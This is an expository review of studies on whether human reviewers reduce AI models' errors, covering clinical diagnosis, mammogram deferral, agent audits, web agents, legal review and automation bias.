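In all seven studies, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The accuracy figures below come from Campagner and colleagues, and the catch and false-override rates are calculated from their counts. Because the clinicians made their own diagnosis first, these rates may differ from those of a reviewer who starts from the model's output.

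| Study | Clinician alone | AI alone | Final decision | Catch rate | False-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
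| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

Synergy appeared in three studies, which covered spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal endoscopy. Catching a large share of the AI's errors did not guarantee it. The radiologists who read knee MRIs caught 66% of the AI's errors but still made its results worse, because they also overruled a fifth of its correct answers. The colorectal endoscopists, who did achieve synergy, caught only 42% of the errors but overruled just 5% of the correct answers.

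In all seven studies, clinicians with the AI made better final decisions than clinicians alone, but in four of them the AI did better still by itself. A hospital that compared only clinicians with and without the AI would have called all seven a success and would not have seen the AI's advantage in those four.

Those four studies are the only ones in which the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it, so its remaining errors get through. But in their counts for the four studies without synergy, clinicians seldom gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They far more often kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one, by 238 decisions to 21 for knee MRI and 649 to 75 for bleeding risk.

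The radiologists seem to have had trouble telling when they were right to disagree with the AI. When they disagreed, they kept their own answer 91% of the time if it was right and 84% of the time if it was wrong. For the colorectal endoscopists, those rates were 64% and only 23%.

If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, it is right in most of the disagreements where one of them is right, so a doctor who always keeps her own answer will introduce more errors than she corrects. As the AI improves, she needs to get better at judging disagreements, even if she is always attentive.

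The evidence for a trap is suggestive at best. The studies differed in their doctors, images and AI systems, and none varied only the AI's accuracy. Five used a simulated AI, and both studies with a real AI showed synergy. Some of the differences are also small, such as the half point between the AI and the final decision for inflammatory lesions. Three studies report more decisions than their numbers of readers and images would produce, including 840 for 21 readers and 20 ECGs, so their exact figures deserve some caution.

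### Why errors have to differ

A reviewer can correct a model only where she is right and it is wrong. For example, a model might err on 10% of cases and a doctor on 20%. If the doctor also gets all the model's errors wrong, she can't correct any of them unless checking the output makes her reconsider. If their errors are independent, she knows the right answer in 80% of the cases the model gets wrong.

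*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who makes a numerical forecast and can adjust it after seeing an AI's. She knows how good her own forecasts are and how closely the AI's forecasts resemble them, but she doesn't know how accurate the AI is. This is common because finding out the true values may be harder than getting a hundred forecasts from a model.

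Their method takes the part of the AI's forecast that hers could not have predicted and moves her forecast slightly in that direction. If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relationship to the truth, this is guaranteed to improve on her own forecasts. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when

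γ < δ × (share of the variation in her forecasts that is noise)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's (a measure of how far they move together), and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth. The more their errors overlap, the better the AI has to be, or the worse the person, for the combination to beat the person alone. This is a lower standard than synergy.

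Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation for GPT-5 models. It was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.216 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Part of the ForecastBench correlation is probably unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Still, a correlation that high leaves the AI little room to correct people's forecasts.

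The researchers tried prompts that told the model to look for what others might have missed. Only one, an instruction to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments, made the correlation negative, lowering it from 0.216 to −0.338. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, but the mean squared error of the combined human and model forecasts fell slightly, from 0.00510 under the ordinary prompt to 0.00490. The most accurate model may therefore not be the most useful one for a hospital's doctors to work with.

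Shared errors do further harm if people don't realize they are shared. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses correlation neglect, the habit of treating two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence. It gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A person flagged once has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, which rises to 83.1% with a second, independent flag. But if the AI has read the same X-ray and repeats the doctor's mistakes, the chance is still 6.5% after both flags. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation will treat many healthy people.

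In one mathematical model, a doctor and an AI each draw on a pool of clues, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. She weighs both sources by their accuracy but ignores the overlap. If the overlap is below one half, the AI always improves her decisions. Above one half, the AI helps only if it reaches a certain strength. A weaker AI makes her decisions worse, because she counts the shared clues twice and gets little new information.

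The AI can also be so precise that it does better without the doctor. With an overlap of 67%, and a doctor whose evidence is as precise as her background knowledge, synergy occurs only if the AI's precision is between about 0.68 and 1.10 times hers. Above 75% overlap, it never occurs. These thresholds come from a simplified model with normally distributed clues, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real settings to future work. Still, their reasoning suggests that a reviewer adds most when she has evidence the AI lacks, as when a doctor rings the ward about a puzzling letter instead of just rereading it.

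### Why good calibration is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules that combine several parties' probabilities into an answer to a yes-or-no question. They prove that, even if every party is perfectly calibrated, any such rule will in some situations be less accurate than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. A doctor and a model therefore can't rule out this outcome by stating honest probabilities and letting the more confident one decide. Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as being about rules that use only overall accuracy, but it covers rules that use each party's probability for every case.

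In an invented example with 200 letters, the doctor and the model each estimate the probability that a letter is urgent.

| Doctor's probability | Model's probability | Letters | Actually urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 90 | 20 |

The doctor and the model are both perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 letters to which the doctor gives a 90% chance of being urgent, 90 are urgent, and of the 100 to which she gives a 20% chance, 20 are. The same is true of the model. Each alone classifies 170 of the 200 letters correctly, or 85%.

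When the two disagree, one puts the probability of "urgent" at 90% and the other at 20%, which means the second is 80% confident in "routine". The more confident party says "urgent" and is wrong all 20 times, so following it gets only 80% right overall. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55%, which leads to the same wrong answers. Calling a letter urgent only when both say so would get 90% right, but knowing that takes records of how often letters turn out to be urgent when the two disagree, not just the probabilities.

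The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't mean that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues point to two things that make combining answers work elsewhere. One is independence between the parties' errors, which nobody can ensure for a doctor and a model. The other is learning from data how the parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth, as learning to defer does.

The theorem's one exception is that a party who is completely certain, and calibrated, can safely overrule the other. Even 95% confidence is not enough, because it may no longer be justified once we know the other party's view, just as the doctor's 90% was worthless on the letters to which the model gave 20%. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes.

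For the strong model with 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who followed this advice might catch only 4. If she made no correct output wrong, 16 errors would remain, compared with 57 when she corrected everything that looked wrong. She would still have to judge correctly which errors are obvious, since four mistaken overrides among the 980 correct outputs would cancel the gain.

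## Where human review has reduced model errors

A study can show that human review reduces a model's errors only if it also measures the model's errors without review. Many studies only compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't. In all seven of Campagner and colleagues' clinical studies, clinicians did better with the AI than without it. In four of them, however, the AI alone made fewer errors than the clinicians who used it.

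### Three baselines

Suppose a model sorts 90% of referral letters correctly, while a doctor sorts 80% correctly alone and 86% when she decides with the model's help. The model's help makes her 6 percentage points more accurate, but her review adds 40 errors per 1,000 letters compared with using the model alone.

Researchers can also compare the combination with whichever of the two is more accurate alone. A combination that beats this baseline has synergy, and it necessarily beats the model too. One that falls short of it may still have reduced the model's errors. If the model were right on 80% of the letters and the doctor on 90%, a combined score of 86% would be worse than the doctor alone but would still remove 60 of the model's 200 errors per 1,000. (The hospital would do better still to leave all the letters to the doctor, if she had the time.)

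### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions, so they yielded 370 results.

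The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality. To compare them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the spread of the scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / SD

Here M₁ is the average score of the combination, M₀ is the average score of the baseline, and SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If doctors using AI average 74 points on a test, the baseline is 76 and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about −0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Converting g into errors per thousand requires knowing the standard deviation.

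| Experiments | Baseline | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| All | People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People more accurate than the AI | Better of the two (the people) | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI more accurate than the people | Better of the two (the AI) | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| AI more accurate than the people | People alone | +0.74 | 0.63 to 0.85 |

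The often-quoted overall figure of −0.23 compares the combination of people and AI with whichever was more accurate alone. That baseline is sometimes the AI and sometimes the people, so the separate figures are more useful here. Where the AI was more accurate, adding people made its results worse on average (−0.54). Where the people were more accurate, the combination beat them by 0.46, and so it beat the weaker AI by more than that.

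In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to runtime review. Results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the average effect of combining person and AI, compared with the better of the two working alone, was −0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19, but this average is based on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the combination did better on creative tasks because they include a lot of routine filling-in, which a person can leave to the AI. Giving people the AI's confidence figures or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

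These averages cover very different experiments. In the comparisons with the better of the person or the AI alone, about 98% of the variation in results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, and the researchers could explain only some of it. The participants included doctors, students and online crowdworkers, and researchers chose the tasks, which may not resemble a hospital's. Publication bias is unlikely to explain the losses, because journals would presumably favour studies in which combining people and AI worked.

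The collection ends in June 2023, and models have improved greatly since. If the pattern still holds, reviewers will do harm on more tasks as models improve. But the pattern may have changed, since only about a tenth of the results concerned the open-ended work that people now often give to language models.

### Bird photographs and fake hotel reviews

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that one group of researchers ran on different tasks. Two of the tasks are easy to compare because the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy were the same. Participants saw an item and the AI's prediction, and some also saw how accurate the AI was on items of that type.

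| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In the bird task, human judgement reduced the AI's errors from 270 per 1,000 to 100, so the participants must have corrected at least 170 of the 270 errors, or about 63%. In the hotel review task, errors rose from 270 per 1,000 to 310. The participants must have changed at least 40 of the AI's 730 right answers to wrong ones, plus one more for each mistake they corrected.

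The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, so the difference came from the people. Their accuracy on the hotel reviews was barely better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

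### Whether participants learned from their mistakes

In a typical experiment from the meta-analysis, participants attended one session, had no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this makes people look worse at working with AI than they are. Participants who never see the right answers can hardly learn when the AI tends to be wrong.

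The re-analysis covers all 74 papers and counts each as one study. Only 10 included a condition with outcome feedback, in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. The baseline is again the human alone or the model alone, whichever performed better.

| Condition | Results | g | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
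| AI explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but people may learn from feedback which explanations to distrust. When people saw no explanations, the researchers found no good evidence that feedback made a difference.

The evidence is still thin. Both positive averages have intervals that include zero, so the data don't establish that feedback produces synergy. They more firmly support the claim that explanations do better with feedback than without it, with an estimated difference of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues added the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a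 time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still call their results correlational and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

Outcome feedback is also easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a hospital. A doctor who changes a letter from "routine" to "urgent" may wait weeks to learn whether she was right, or may never learn.

### Mammograms

Some of the clearest comparisons between human review combined with a model and a model alone come from medical systems that defer cases to clinicians. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, describe CoDoC, which decides whether to use a diagnostic AI's output or hand the case to clinicians. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023, so its diagnostic models are now several years old.

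CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and uses only its confidence score. Setting it up requires past cases that include the AI's score, the clinician's decision, and the correct diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. From these, CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinician does better at each score, and it defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better. Cancers are rare in screening, so only a handful may fall near any given score, and a rule fitted to those few could fail on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

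The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. The researchers reported sensitivity, the share of cancers flagged, and specificity, the share of women without cancer who were cleared. Converting these rates to numbers of women gives the following approximate counts.

| Who decides | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total errors |
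|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 145 | 1,552 | 1,697 |
| First human reader alone | 154 | 1,832 | 1,986 |
| AI with deferral to that reader, set to reduce false alarms | 147 | 890 | 1,037 |
| AI with deferral to that reader, set to find more cancers | 113 | 2,086 | 2,199 |

With the setting that reduces false alarms, deferring some mammograms to a human reader cut the AI's error rate from 6.6% to 4.0%. This took about 0.15 human readings per woman, or about six readings for each error avoided. The combination showed synergy, with a lower error rate than either the AI or the reader alone, even though the reader looked at only a small share of the mammograms.

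The setting that finds more cancers is harder to judge. It found 32 more than the AI alone but raised over 500 additional false alarms, so the total number of errors went up. A screening programme might well accept that exchange, since a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary follow-up. But an AI can also find more cancers at the cost of more false alarms if someone simply lowers its threshold, so this result is weaker evidence that the human readings helped. (The researchers counted the loss of specificity as acceptable because it was within a margin of five percentage points.)

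Screening in England normally uses two readers, with a third opinion if necessary. When CoDoC deferred to that whole process, it again did better than the AI alone, and slightly better than double reading. The paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives compared with double reading, but the specificities in its results imply a reduction of about 20%.

Radiologists had read the mammograms between 2012 and 2015 in the ordinary course of their work, and the researchers later calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had used only some of those readings. Google DeepMind (2023), whose staff helped to build the system, therefore describes the medical settings as "hypothetical". In practice, a radiologist who received only the cases that were difficult for an AI might work more carefully, or tire sooner.

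### Other tests on medical images

CoDoC also beat the AI alone in two American sets of mammograms. In one, other developers had built the diagnostic AI, and deferral raised sensitivity from 86.7% to 96.7% and specificity from 70.0% to 90.9%. The gain in sensitivity came from detecting cancer in just three more women, because the test set contained only about 30 cancers, but the gain in specificity was measured on thousands of women.

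The results for tuberculosis varied by AI system. Dvijotham and colleagues tested five commercial systems on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, using a laboratory test as the standard. For three systems, deferring some cases to clinicians reduced false positives by 5 to 15% compared with either the AI or the clinicians alone, at about the same sensitivity. For the other two, they showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. The clinicians' readings were the same throughout, so whether deferring to them helped depended on the AI system and how well its confidence score identified its mistakes.

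*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared an AI with one emergency physician on chest X-rays and simulated two ways of combining their readings. Flagging an X-ray when either of them saw a problem gave a sensitivity of 90.0%, but specificity fell from 97.0% for the AI alone to 90.0%. Flagging it only when both saw a problem raised specificity to 99.5%, with a sensitivity of 45.0%. The rules themselves determine the direction of these changes, because the "either" rule can never flag fewer X-rays than the AI alone and the "both" rule can never flag more. The physician never worked with the AI, so the study is more a reason to run a trial than evidence that such a team would succeed.

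A trial in a screening clinic would avoid many of these problems if the researchers also scored the AI's own reading of each image.

### Matching patients to appointments

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, tested deferral on a task in which one decision limits the next. Participants assigned 20 patients to ten appointment slots, two per slot, in a fictional hospital. Some patients were more likely to attend at certain times, and the aim was to maximize attendance.

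The researchers' system, CoMatch, first makes the assignments it is most confident in and leaves the rest to a person, who sees only the remaining patients and slots. The researchers varied the number of patients left to participants from 5 to 20, then used the results to find the best number.

The 800 participants, recruited online, completed 6,400 tasks assigning patients to appointments. Results were best when the algorithm assigned 2 patients and the participant assigned 18. This division outperformed both the algorithm alone and the participants alone. The study measured the expected number of patients who would attend, which is not quite an error rate, but better matches mean fewer wasted appointments.

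People could be expected to improve on the algorithm because the researchers gave them better information. Participants saw accurate estimates of each patient's chance of attending, shown as shades of green, while the algorithm had deliberately inaccurate ones. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues chose this setup to represent professionals who know more about a patient than the model does. The study therefore shows what can happen when people have this advantage, but it doesn't measure how often real professionals have it.

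Participants had two minutes per task, and results got worse when they had to assign more than 18 patients. The researchers suggest that larger tasks overloaded them. The time limit probably contributed too, since the researchers filled any unfinished assignments at random. The best division of work between person and algorithm also depended on the participant. The top 40% did best when they assigned all 20 patients themselves, while the middle 20% did best with 15.

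### AI agents that audit medical records

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked how much human review an AI agent would need to reach a chosen level of reliability. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one type of audit, the agent had to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the relevant measurements, apply the clinical standard, choose one of four verdicts and state its confidence.

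Verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a human reviewer, and the rest would stand. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

R = q × a + (1 − q) × h

where q is the share of verdicts that stand without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those, and h is the accuracy of the reviewed verdicts. The researchers measured q and a. They did not use any reviewers, and simply assumed that h was 90%.

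Each threshold was set on half of the cases and tested on the other half. A system qualified at a target of 76% only if the lower end of the estimated range for its score on the second half was at least 76%.

| System | Accuracy alone | Share sent for review | Estimated accuracy with review | Lowest h that would still qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 67.7% |
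| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | Did not qualify |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence was a poorer guide to which of its answers were right. The formula implies that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the verdicts that skipped review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, accuracy was practically unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a hospital could not have predicted the reviewers' workload from accuracy scores.

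The systems also differed in how finely they expressed confidence. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the researchers' requirement was one that sent everything to human review. The final accuracy is then just the reviewers' assumed accuracy, with no contribution from the agent.

The baseline in this study is the model alone, and 14 of the 16 systems qualified with only part of their work reviewed. But the improvement depends on reviewers being 90% accurate. Clinicians' final decisions did not reach that level in any of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, although those tasks were different. The reviewers here would also get the cases that the agents found hardest. Chatrath and colleagues recognize this, so they report the lowest reviewer accuracy that would be sufficient for each system. By that measure,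 the result is fairly robust for Sonnet 5 but not for GPT-5.6-Luna.

A reviewer reduces errors if she is right more often than the agent on the cases she receives, even if she is right less than 90% of the time. If Sonnet 5 was about equally accurate on both halves of the audits, it was right on fewer than half of the verdicts it sent for review. A reviewer who was right on 60% of them would therefore have reduced errors, but not enough to bring the system up to the target.

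The target was modest, since it allowed almost one verdict in four to be wrong. To reach 85%, every system would have needed review of more than 90% of its cases. Review could not have raised any system's accuracy above 90%, because the assumption about the reviewers sets that limit.

### Agents that use the web

Some agents let people step in before the work is finished. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an agent whose user can revise its plan, take over its browser and approve important actions. On 162 tasks from GAIA, a collection of problems for general AI assistants, the agent completed 30.3% when working alone. With a simulated user who had additional information about the tasks, it completed 51.9%, so failures fell from about 113 to 78.

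The baseline was the model working alone, and the user was another language model instructed to behave as a person would. This simulated user had no tools, so it could not do the research itself. Its main advantage was information the agent lacked, and the comparison can't separate the value of that information from the value of catching the agent's mistakes. Real users also know things an agent doesn't, such as which of two flights they would tolerate, but they may not notice when the agent needs that information.

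Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve employees of a technology company use the same agent. Excluding attempts that timed out or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together failed 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 to list a website's tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 to work out the savings from an aquarium's annual passes. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors and did not run the agent without a user, so these figures can't show whether the users reduced its failures. But many errors got past people who were free to intervene, which makes the simulated result look optimistic.

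*CowPilot* (2025) has better baselines because it compares the agent alone, people alone and the two together. It used 27 tasks from WebArena, a test of agents on websites, and ran the agents on GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite it among the studies in which shared control beat full autonomy. The human participants were three of the paper's own authors, who presumably knew much more than an ordinary customer about how the agent fails.

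### Law students and debt cases

In the United States, a company that sues someone over a debt can win by default if that person doesn't respond. Court staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements, but in Los Angeles they have about four minutes per case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases that the court had granted and report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

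Researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks each requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the files. They trained 66 law students to review cases and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. This is a strong result, but because the comparison was with students working alone, it shows that the assistant reduced the students' errors and doesn't establish whether their review reduced the model's.

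The paper also gives the assistant's own accuracy, which allows the opposite comparison.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
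| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students using the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and less accurate on the seventh. Averaged over all seven, the assistant was right 92.7% of the time alone and 93.7% with a student, a difference that Worledge and colleagues say is not statistically significant. Students were about five points more accurate with the assistant than without it.

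Even so, the result is better than the meta-analysis would suggest, because the assistant was more accurate than the students on every requirement. The students still caught most of its mistakes. The quotations may have helped, since checking a quoted date against the file is quicker than finding it in some 55 pages, but this is a guess because no group of students used the assistant without them. The students also had ten minutes per case, so court staff with four minutes might catch fewer mistakes.

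### What the successful cases share

In all the clear successes, the human judgement included something that the model's output did not. The table shows what that was in each case and whether the person saw the output before deciding.

| Task | Source of the human judgement | Saw the model's output? | Likely source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | Online participants | Yes | Greater skill than the AI |
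| English mammograms | Radiologists' past readings | No | Different mistakes from the AI's |
| Appointments | Online participants | No | Better information, by design |
| GAIA tasks | A language model acting as the user | Yes | Additional information about the task |

Human reviewers can reduce a model's errors without being more skilled than the model overall. The first readers of the English mammograms made more errors than the AI, but CoDoC reduced the AI's errors by using their readings only where they were likely to be better. Identifying those cases required records of the readers' past decisions. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also used records of people's performance to decide how much work to give them.

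In two of the four successes, the humans (radiologists and people assigning appointments) made their own decisions without seeing the model's answer, so a wrong answer could not mislead them. Because nobody was checking a model's output, these results support deferral more than runtime review. The best evidence for runtime review with real people is the bird experiment and the three clinical studies in which Campagner and colleagues found synergy.

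This pattern comes from comparing different experiments, because none of these studies removed the person's advantage to see whether the improvement disappeared. The hotel review results fit the pattern, since participants had no more skill or information than the model and their involvement made the results worse.

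## Why reviewers miss errors and what helps them

In runtime review, the reviewer usually sees the model's answer before forming her own, which is a disadvantage if the model is wrong. The radiologists whose readings improved the English mammogram results had judged the images without any AI suggestion. Experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions show how much seeing a suggestion first can affect a reviewer's judgment.

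### When the model's answer comes first

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, is closely related to anchoring, in which people who hear an answer before forming their own view end up closer to it than they otherwise would. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured the combined effect on 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Every mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

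*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by level of experience. The last column below is calculated from the other two, for the 40 images that included wrong suggestions.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
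| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The third column is the catch rate. The suggestions alone were wrong on 30% of these images, so review by the two less experienced groups would have added errors, and review by the most experienced group would have removed very few.

The AI was simulated, and users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often. In a clinic, readers might catch more errors because a patient's health is at stake, or fewer because a more accurate system gives them less reason to doubt it.

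A wrong suggestion can also change how hard a radiologist looks. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report from AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed a cancer. Readers also spent less time looking at those cases. This suggests that a false all-clear makes readers end their search early, rather than only changing their judgment after a careful search.

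Experience may protect people better against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers chose it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The groups were small, but unlike the mammography table, these results include a comparison with unaided reading.

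Language models give advice in paragraphs, which may be more persuasive than a category on a scale. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors.

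About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and those given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given correct advice. Because the trial didn't compare flawed advice with no advice, some of that gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice. The model's age matters less than usual here because the researchers wrote the errors themselves.

### Confident checks that miss the defect

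Reviewers who don't simply accept an answer may still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its code directly into the participant's file. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied tests in two others, where a comment explained why, and passed the tests but had a silent defect in the last two. The researchers told participants beforehand that the tests covered only basic functionality.

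Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced every silent defect to the point where the participant stopped checking.

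| Where the checking stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Checked in general terms, for example by asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 misses, participants had tested nothing specific to the task. Telling them to review carefully would probably not have helped much, because most had already done more than the study required. They needed to know what could go wrong with the particular code they were reviewing.

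The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants also had little at stake, and one said they would have checked more if the task had mattered. On the other hand, the agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, which gave participants much more reason to be on guard than people who use a good agent every day.

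### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A reviewer who reads 100 letters from a model with a 2% error rate will find about two mistakes if she misses none. It is hard to keep looking carefully for errors this rare. One regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment described checking the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

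Reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, even if their attention never slips. Suppose an odd turn of phrase appears in 60% of wrong summaries and 5% of right ones. If 20% of summaries are wrong, a summary with the odd phrase has a 75% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer who corrects whatever is probably wrong will correct it. If only 2% are wrong, the chance falls to about 20%, and the same reviewer lets it pass. Relying on this sign alone, she catches 60% of the errors in the first case and none in the second. To catch the errors she now misses, she would have to check each suspicious summary more closely, which takes time.

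*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* raises the same issue for a radiologist who sees more cancers than usual because an AI has sorted the mammograms by risk. She may change her threshold for raising an alarm without noticing. Selective review therefore also gives reviewers more reason to keep looking, because the outputs they receive contain more errors.

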